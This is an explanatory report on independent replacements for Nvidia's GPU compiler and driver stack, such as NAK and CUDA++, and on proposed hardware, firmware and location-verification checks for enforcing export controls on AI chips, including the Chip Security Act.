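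The 90 percent figure comes from a comparison of two graphics drivers, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a slightly weaker assembler might slow training. It does not measure how NAK's best code would compare with cuBLAS. Replacing ptxas affects every kernel the compiler generates, while replacing cuBLAS affects only part of a training step. If an entire training run slowed to 90 percent of its former speed, a 90-day run would take 100 days. Kernels that mostly wait for memory would probably slow down less.

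NAK also benefits from Nvidia's help. Its developers worked out instruction timings by experiment and had to allow for the worst case until Nvidia supplied the actual timings for Turing and later chips. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* says that Red Hat holds the documents containing them under a non-disclosure agreement. NAK's developers also test its encodings against Nvidia's disassembler. A group without Nvidia's cooperation could use NAK's published source code, but would have to measure the timings of future chips itself.

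Mesa warns that support for new hardware may take up to a year after launch. Blackwell brought the largest change to the instruction set since Turing, and the developers struggled to buy the cards. One contributor never got a card and worked only with the disassembler. NVK nevertheless passed the Vulkan tests on Blackwell by August 2025.

The chips that matter most for training are harder for volunteers to obtain. Collabora's *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* says the developers had been unable to test NVK on Hopper because most of them had no access to a Hopper GPU. Nvidia sells no consumer card of that generation. Collabora expected few Linux users to notice, but the gap would be serious for a training cluster built from H100s.

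### CUDA++: a language model without CUDA

*Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes CUDA++, which replaces more of Nvidia's software than any other project discussed here. One engineer built it for the DGX Spark by directing AI coding agents. A program that uses CUDA++ runs without ptxas, libcuda, cuBLAS or any other Nvidia user-space software. It does not use PTX either.

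The first kernel ran on 26 September 2026. By 2 October, the project had tested nine mathematical functions on every possible 32-bit input, about 4.3 billion values. On 21 October, CUDA++ served a language model with 35 billion parameters, and its output was identical to an exact reference calculation on the CPU. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less arithmetic than its size suggests.

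CUDA++ still sends work to the GPU through Nvidia's open kernel module, which Stapleton is also trying to replace. It still uses Nvidia's GSP firmware too, because the chip checks the firmware's signature. Stapleton worked out the machine code using NAK, tests on the chip and the output of Nvidia's compiler as references, but the finished software doesn't need that compiler. Others can use and change CUDA++ under its MIT licence.

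The reported results include no training, which is much more demanding than running a model. They therefore leave out backward kernels, weight updates and the long runs in which a rare numerical error could do damage. They also involve only a single GPU. A cluster would need communication between machines, which NCCL normally provides, and NCCL runs on top of libcuda.

Another open question is how CUDA++ compares with cuBLAS in speed. In Stapleton's own measurements, CUDA++ reached about 115 trillion operations per second on the Spark's tensor cores. At that rate, the example layer's multiplication would take 9.5 milliseconds, while cuBLAS on a B200 takes 0.66 milliseconds for one of the same size. Much of that difference must come from the chips, because the Spark is a far smaller machine. A fair test would run both on the same Spark, but Stapleton's summary of the results doesn't include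 that comparison.

Success on the Spark also does not carry over directly to Nvidia's data-centre chips. The Spark's tensor cores behave much like Ampere's, whereas the B200's have their own memory and work while other instructions run, so a compiler has to coordinate more operations at once. The same features made the Stanford and EPFL team's kernels hard to verify.

### From one machine to a training cluster

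CUDA++ is the best evidence that AI has made it possible to do this kind of work with little time and money. One person went from a first kernel to a working language model in 25 days, on a machine that an individual can afford. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, gives a starting price of $4,999 for the 64GB version. Anthropic's three-day port to AMD, which Downing reported, is further evidence, although in that case the AI could build on a documented instruction set and an open compiler.

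The 25 days do not include the years of work on NAK and earlier assemblers, which Stapleton could draw on. An estimate of the effort needed to do this now can leave those years out, because that work and CUDA++ are both public. The next person can start from both, probably with a better model.

As far as the published results show, AI has not yet made it easier to establish that the code is correct and fast on thousands of data-centre GPUs. basalt's scheduler looked flawless until its developer tried hundreds of kernels. Volta could prove the fastest matrix-multiplication and attention kernels correct only with additions that its users have to trust. In training, the only sign of a wrong wait in one kernel might be that the model learns slightly less well. An operator would have to find such errors on expensive machines that could otherwise be used for training.

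A company or government with a large cluster could pay for that testing. If a weaker assembler reduced its speed by 10 percent, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would do the work of 9,000. That would be expensive, but an operator with no other choice could accept it. One engineer has already shown that ptxas can be replaced for running trained models on a few machines. For large-scale training, the most informative next result would be a comparison with cuBLAS on an H100 or B200, followed by a training run whose loss matches that of the same run on Nvidia's software.

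Replacing the assembler is also easiest for chips already on sale, where it is least needed, because developers can check their assembler's output against that of Nvidia's tools. If Nvidia withheld the compiler for a new chip, they would have no official output to check against. They could still experiment on the chip itself, but progress would probably be slower than it was on the Spark.

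## Drivers, signed firmware and proposed governance checks

Even when an independent assembler produces the cubin file, firmware still has to prepare the GPU and a driver has to load the code before it can run. Most proposals for enforcing rules on AI chips would put a check in the firmware, the driver or the chip's circuits.

### From a cubin to a running kernel

Suppose Triton has compiled the example layer's kernel and a training program is about to use it. The GSP firmware is already running, because the kernel module passed it to the GPU when the driver started, and the chip accepted Nvidia's signature on it.

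To give the program access to the GPU, libcuda first sends requests to the kernel module through *ioctl* calls, the usual way for a Linux program to reach a device driver. It requests an address space, GPU memory and a *channel*, which is a queue for the program's commands. The kernel module forwards much of this work to the part of the resource manager that runs on the GSP. Once libcuda has the memory, it reads the cubin's metadata, copies the machine code to the GPU and fills in any addresses that ptxas could not determine in advance.

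For each launch, libcuda writes a *launch descriptor*, a record of where the code is and what resources it needs. The example layer's descriptor would specify 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, along with the registers and shared memory for each block. libcuda then puts a command that points to this descriptor into the channel and writes to a register to alert the GPU. Circuits on the chip read the command and distribute the blocks among the multiprocessors.

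The kernel module and the GSP firmware are not normally involved in launching individual GPU kernels. They set up the channel, and the program then writes to it directly, which avoids a call into the operating system for each launch. A check in the firmware could therefore deny a program a channel or stop the chip altogether, but under this arrangement it would not inspect each GPU kernel.

Much of what libcuda does here is no longer secret. Mesa lists official Nvidia header files that describe the GPU's commands, and the open kernel module contains further examples. Stapleton used the module's public headers to write a substitute for this part of libcuda in about 900 lines. A full replacement would be much larger, because libcuda also compiles PTX and replays CUDA graphs, among other things.

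| Layer | Job | Source code | Does the chip require Nvidia's signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubin | Holds the kernel's machine code | Output of ptxas or a substitute | No |
| libcuda | Loads the code and launches kernels | Closed | No |
| Kernel module | Gives programs access to the GPU | Open | No |
| GSP firmware | Initialises and manages the chip | Closed | Yes |
| Boot code in the chip | Begins the signature checks | Closed and fixed at manufacture | An owner cannot replace it |

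CUDA++, which runs its own machine code without libcuda, is good evidence for the first two answers. The third follows from the kernel module's open licence and design. (Some Linux systems load only kernel modules with an approved signature, but that is a rule of the operating system, and its owner can usually choose which signatures to approve.)

Signing the GSP firmware lets Nvidia control what the firmware contains but not, by itself, who uses it, since the same signed file works for any owner of a compatible GPU. To use the firmware for a governance check, Nvidia would have to add the check to a new version and get that version onto the chips.

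### Operating licences and off-switches

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. It could also require an *operating licence*, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. With a 30-day licence, for example, a smuggled chip would stop working within 30 days of its last renewal.

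The CNAS proposal relies on signed firmware at first and on special hardware later. In the short term, the manufacturer could add an early form of the licence to exported chips through a firmware update. A later generation of chips would show visible signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine them. The final generation would resist tampering without inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build the necessary security in 18 months to four years.

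Many of the features needed for the proposed governance checks already exist. Phones use them to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are intact. But companies have generally not designed the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore recommended public prizes for finding weaknesses before governments rely on these features for exports to countries such as China.

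Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would depend on new hardware from the start. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding them to AI accelerators as a basis for international agreements. The related *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a compliance processor on the device that decides whether a computation may run. The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the processor, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

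Such rules could limit the type and size of computations, and a check at this level would work whichever compiler produced the kernel. But the size of a training run is hard to measure from inside one chip. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the 565 trillion operations per second that cuBLAS reached on an H100 in PyTorch's tests, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take about 205 days to reach that threshold. Each GPU would do a ten-thousandth of the work, so the processors would have to combine their counts securely to detect that the run was large.

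Another approach limits how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests verifying how the chips in a cluster connect and, if the risks and the law justify it, capping the number of accelerators an owner can link. The check would have to be in the firmware or hardware that controls the links. A cap in NCCL would not be enough, because users can build their own version of the library.

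*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) compares firmware and hardware more directly. Its researchers had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that uses security hardware already on the chip. They still consider this the fastest option to deploy, but warn that a sophisticated physical attack could target its single point of failure. Their new design would spread thousands of small security blocks through future chips, each checking separately for a current authorisation. This should be much harder to defeat, but it can't protect existing chips.

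### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia opposes any control that could disable its chips remotely. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that its GPUs neither have nor should have such features. The chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Nvidia objects in particular to controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent, and to those that concentrate control in a single point. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* links the statement to Chinese authorities' earlier questions about the security of Nvidia's chips.

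The CNAS proposal avoids some of these problems. Owners would know about the operating licence, and CNAS would apply it mainly to data-centre chips, so most hospital scanners would not need a licence. The concern about a single point of control is harder to answer. If a licence issuer's systems failed for longer than the licences lasted, lawful data centres could stop working along with unlawful ones. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key might be able to authorise smuggled chips.

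Splitting the authority could reduce both risks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions systems in which several parties must jointly authorise a chip's use. If any three of five issuers could renew a licence, one failed or dishonest issuer could not stop the chips or authorise them alone. The chip's manufacturer would still design the check, so users would have to trust the manufacturer or have someone inspect the design.

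### Checking where a chip is

Location checks need not disable anything. In *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

kilometres of fibre away. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts it within 200 kilometres of the server. Indirect routes and busy network equipment slow the reply and make the limit looser, so the system needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Delays can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer.

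According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. By the formula above, 20 miles corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell which country a chip near the Singapore–Malaysia border is in.

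The timing is useful only if the server knows which chip replied. Proposals normally have firmware sign the reply with a secret key inside the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, since its chips already have the communication hardware. Transformer cites research suggesting that rolling out the update might cost less than a million dollars. That is a small sum for Nvidia, but it excludes the cost of running the servers and investigating suspicious results.

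Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract keys. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but it is unclear from these tests how well it would work among hundreds of thousands of similar chips or as the chips age.

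CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment of these checks so far. It judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, says the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

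CSET nevertheless warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that others have neglected. It expects the checks to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but not to end smuggling. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid the conflict of interest a chip designer would have in checking on its own customers.

### Nvidia's own location software

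In December 2025, Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service as an optional tool that data-centre operators would install themselves to follow their GPUs' power use, temperature and errors. The company stressed that the software could not modify a GPU and that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology.

The service uses a program, or agent, on each server to send data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent is open source, so customers can see what it collects. According to Nvidia's installation instructions, it needs Nvidia's data-centre driver and a proprietary management package.

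A second function, *attestation*, depends on the chip itself. According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a key on the device. An Nvidia server compares these measurements with reference values from the company's own firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. The agent can be open without weakening this check, because changing its code does not give anyone the signing key.

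Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 without attestation, so it has no equivalent signed proof of their identity.

A passed check shows that a real Nvidia GPU is running approved firmware, but not where the GPU is, who is using it or what it is computing. According to Nvidia's technical description, operators group machines by the location they enrolled them under, but the description does not explain how the service would verify that location independently.

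Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that, as part of its export compliance, it will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date.

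At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to an estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would be the least likely to have the agent installed. The requirement should be more useful for finding chips that a known customer enrols and later moves, because those chips' reports would stop or change.

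### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification for certain exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The 29 August version (US House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Covered chips would have to meet it before being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and the technology would have to be feasible on the day of enactment.

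The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) could be satisfied without relying on any layer of the GPU. It accepts regular audits at the customer's site, or a certificate from a US company that keeps secure control of the chips, which would suit an American cloud provider with data centres abroad. It also accepts a ping to a trusted server through "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms", and the Commerce Department could approve other methods.

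If the reply to the ping depended only on libcuda or a program on the server, the owner would control the software that produced it. Signed firmware with a key inside the chip gives stronger evidence because the chip will reject any version the owner writes.

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill amounts to a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them, so a company could presumably still choose to build one. Transformer makes the narrower point that measuring a delay requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

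The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether the technology is ready, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing from the company, which did not respond to requests for comment. The later expansion of Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible, although enrolling cooperative customers is easier than tracking chips whose owners want to hide them.

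The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, the bill's supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

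The Act was still not law on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was considering it alongside other chip bills. The head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of these bills passing as high as 65 percent.

The table shows where each proposal would place its check:

| Proposal | Layer it relies on | Result of a failed check |
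|---|---|---|
| CNAS, early stage | Signed firmware | The licence lapses |
| CNAS, later stages | Security module in the chip, with signed firmware | The chip stops |
| flexHEG | Tamper-resistant compliance processor | The device refuses the computation |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of circuits across the chip | The affected circuits stop working |
| Ping-based location check | Firmware, a key in the chip and outside servers | Investigators get a lead |
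| Fleet Intelligence | Driver and agent, with a key in the chip for attestation | The operator sees a warning |
| Chip Security Act | Firmware or software for pings, and none for audits | Depends on the final rules |

### Whether the assembler is already a control point

None of these proposals puts a check in the assembler, although Triton, XLA and TVM all normally need Nvidia's translator to produce machine code. That dependence might seem to already give Nvidia, or a government that could give it orders, control over what people can run.

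The argument is strongest for new chips. Each generation needs a translator that supports it, and Nvidia has the only one until outsiders have had time to build a substitute. For example, Triton could not compile for the DGX Spark without a suitable ptxas.

Nvidia also controls the updates, and can end the licence in a country where it stops providing the software. A large cloud company would probably comply, since it has contracts and assets to protect. An old copy of ptxas would also become increasingly inconvenient for it, because Triton and XLA may start to generate PTX that the old copy cannot read. Their users would then have to keep old compiler versions or maintain their own. A smuggler who has already broken export law has less reason to care about the licence, but would face the same technical problem.

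Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, works offline, and copies are already on servers around the world. Nvidia cannot disable those copies by withholding new releases. Even to restrict ptxas for a new chip, Nvidia would have to supply it to every legitimate buyer while keeping it from everyone who might pass it on.

The assembler also lacks the information that most governance rules need. PTX for the example layer describes a matrix multiplication with a bias and GELU, but does not include the owner's name, the country or the number of GPUs. The same kernel could be used in a hospital's language model or an unauthorised training run. Developers can also compile it on a computer without a GPU, so ptxas may run in a different place from the chip.

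The amount of training also can't be inferred from the amount of compiling. If a GPU ran only the example layer's multiplication, which takes 1.95 milliseconds, it would launch it about four billion times in 90 days, but ptxas would have to compile it only once.

Nvidia could gain more control through its toolchain by designing future chips to run only kernels whose machine code is signed, much as phones accept only approved applications. But ML compilers generate new kernels constantly, and a single autotuning search can produce thousands. Either every user's computer would need to be able to sign them, or every compilation would require a connection to Nvidia. Even then, the signature would show which compiler produced the kernel but not who was running it.

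Open compilers can switch to another vendor's GPUs, as their support for AMD shows. On Nvidia's GPUs, NAK and CUDA++ have replaced ptxas, Nvidia's assembler, for some uses. Refusing to supply the assembler would delay a capable developer and raise its costs, but it is better suited to slowing the adoption of new chips than to enforcing a detailed rule about their use.

### How the same objections apply to lower layers

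Moving a check into the driver, the firmware or the hardware solves some of these problems.

| Objection | Driver | Signed firmware | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing copies keep working | Applies | Applies unless the chip requires current firmware | Does not apply to new chips, but older chips have no check |
| The layer lacks information about the user and place | Applies in part | Applies in part | Applies in part |
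| Buyers can change suppliers | Applies | Applies | Applies |

A check in the driver is only slightly stronger than one in the assembler. libcuda runs on the machine that contains the GPU, so it can report which chip it is using and how often programs launch kernels. But existing releases would still work offline on the chips they support. The check also wouldn't stop people who replace libcuda, or who modify the kernel module if Nvidia moved the check there. Driver checks are therefore best suited to customers who want to show that they comply.

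The signature makes firmware a better place for a check, but older firmware still has a valid signature. A new check therefore reaches a chip already in use only if the owner installs the update or the chip refuses outdated versions. CNAS's security module is meant to make chips refuse them. Nvidia can install the check at the factory on chips it has not yet shipped, which is one reason to attach a requirement to exports.

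A hardware check is part of the chip, so there is no older copy to revert to. But it takes the longest to introduce, because engineers have to design and test it, manufacturers have to produce the new chips, and data centres have to buy them. Meanwhile, every chip without the check continues to work. A mistake in the circuits would be much harder to correct than one in firmware, which is why the flexHEG memo calls for rules that decision-makers can update.

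Even a hardware check cannot establish who legally owns a chip or whether that owner is allowed to have it, although the chip can prove its identity with a key and help a server estimate its location. CNAS and CSET therefore rely on records kept outside the chip. CNAS calls for a way to track ownership, and CSET wants a single organisation to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales.

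A location check would also miss remote users, because someone in a restricted country can rent a GPU that stays where its export licence requires. The US Commerce Department has issued separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is implementing worldwide. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that these rules particularly concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Enforcing them depends mainly on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, because the GPU receives the same commands whoever rents it.

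Buyers could respond to a check at any level by changing suppliers. If only Nvidia's chips had one, they could switch to AMD's, and AI agents have made the necessary software work faster. But a US export rule can cover both companies, and CNAS points out that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. If those countries agreed, they could put the same check into nearly all such chips. Huawei's Ascend chips would probably still lack it, but a buyer who chose them would have to port its kernels and accept the speed and supply that Huawei could offer.
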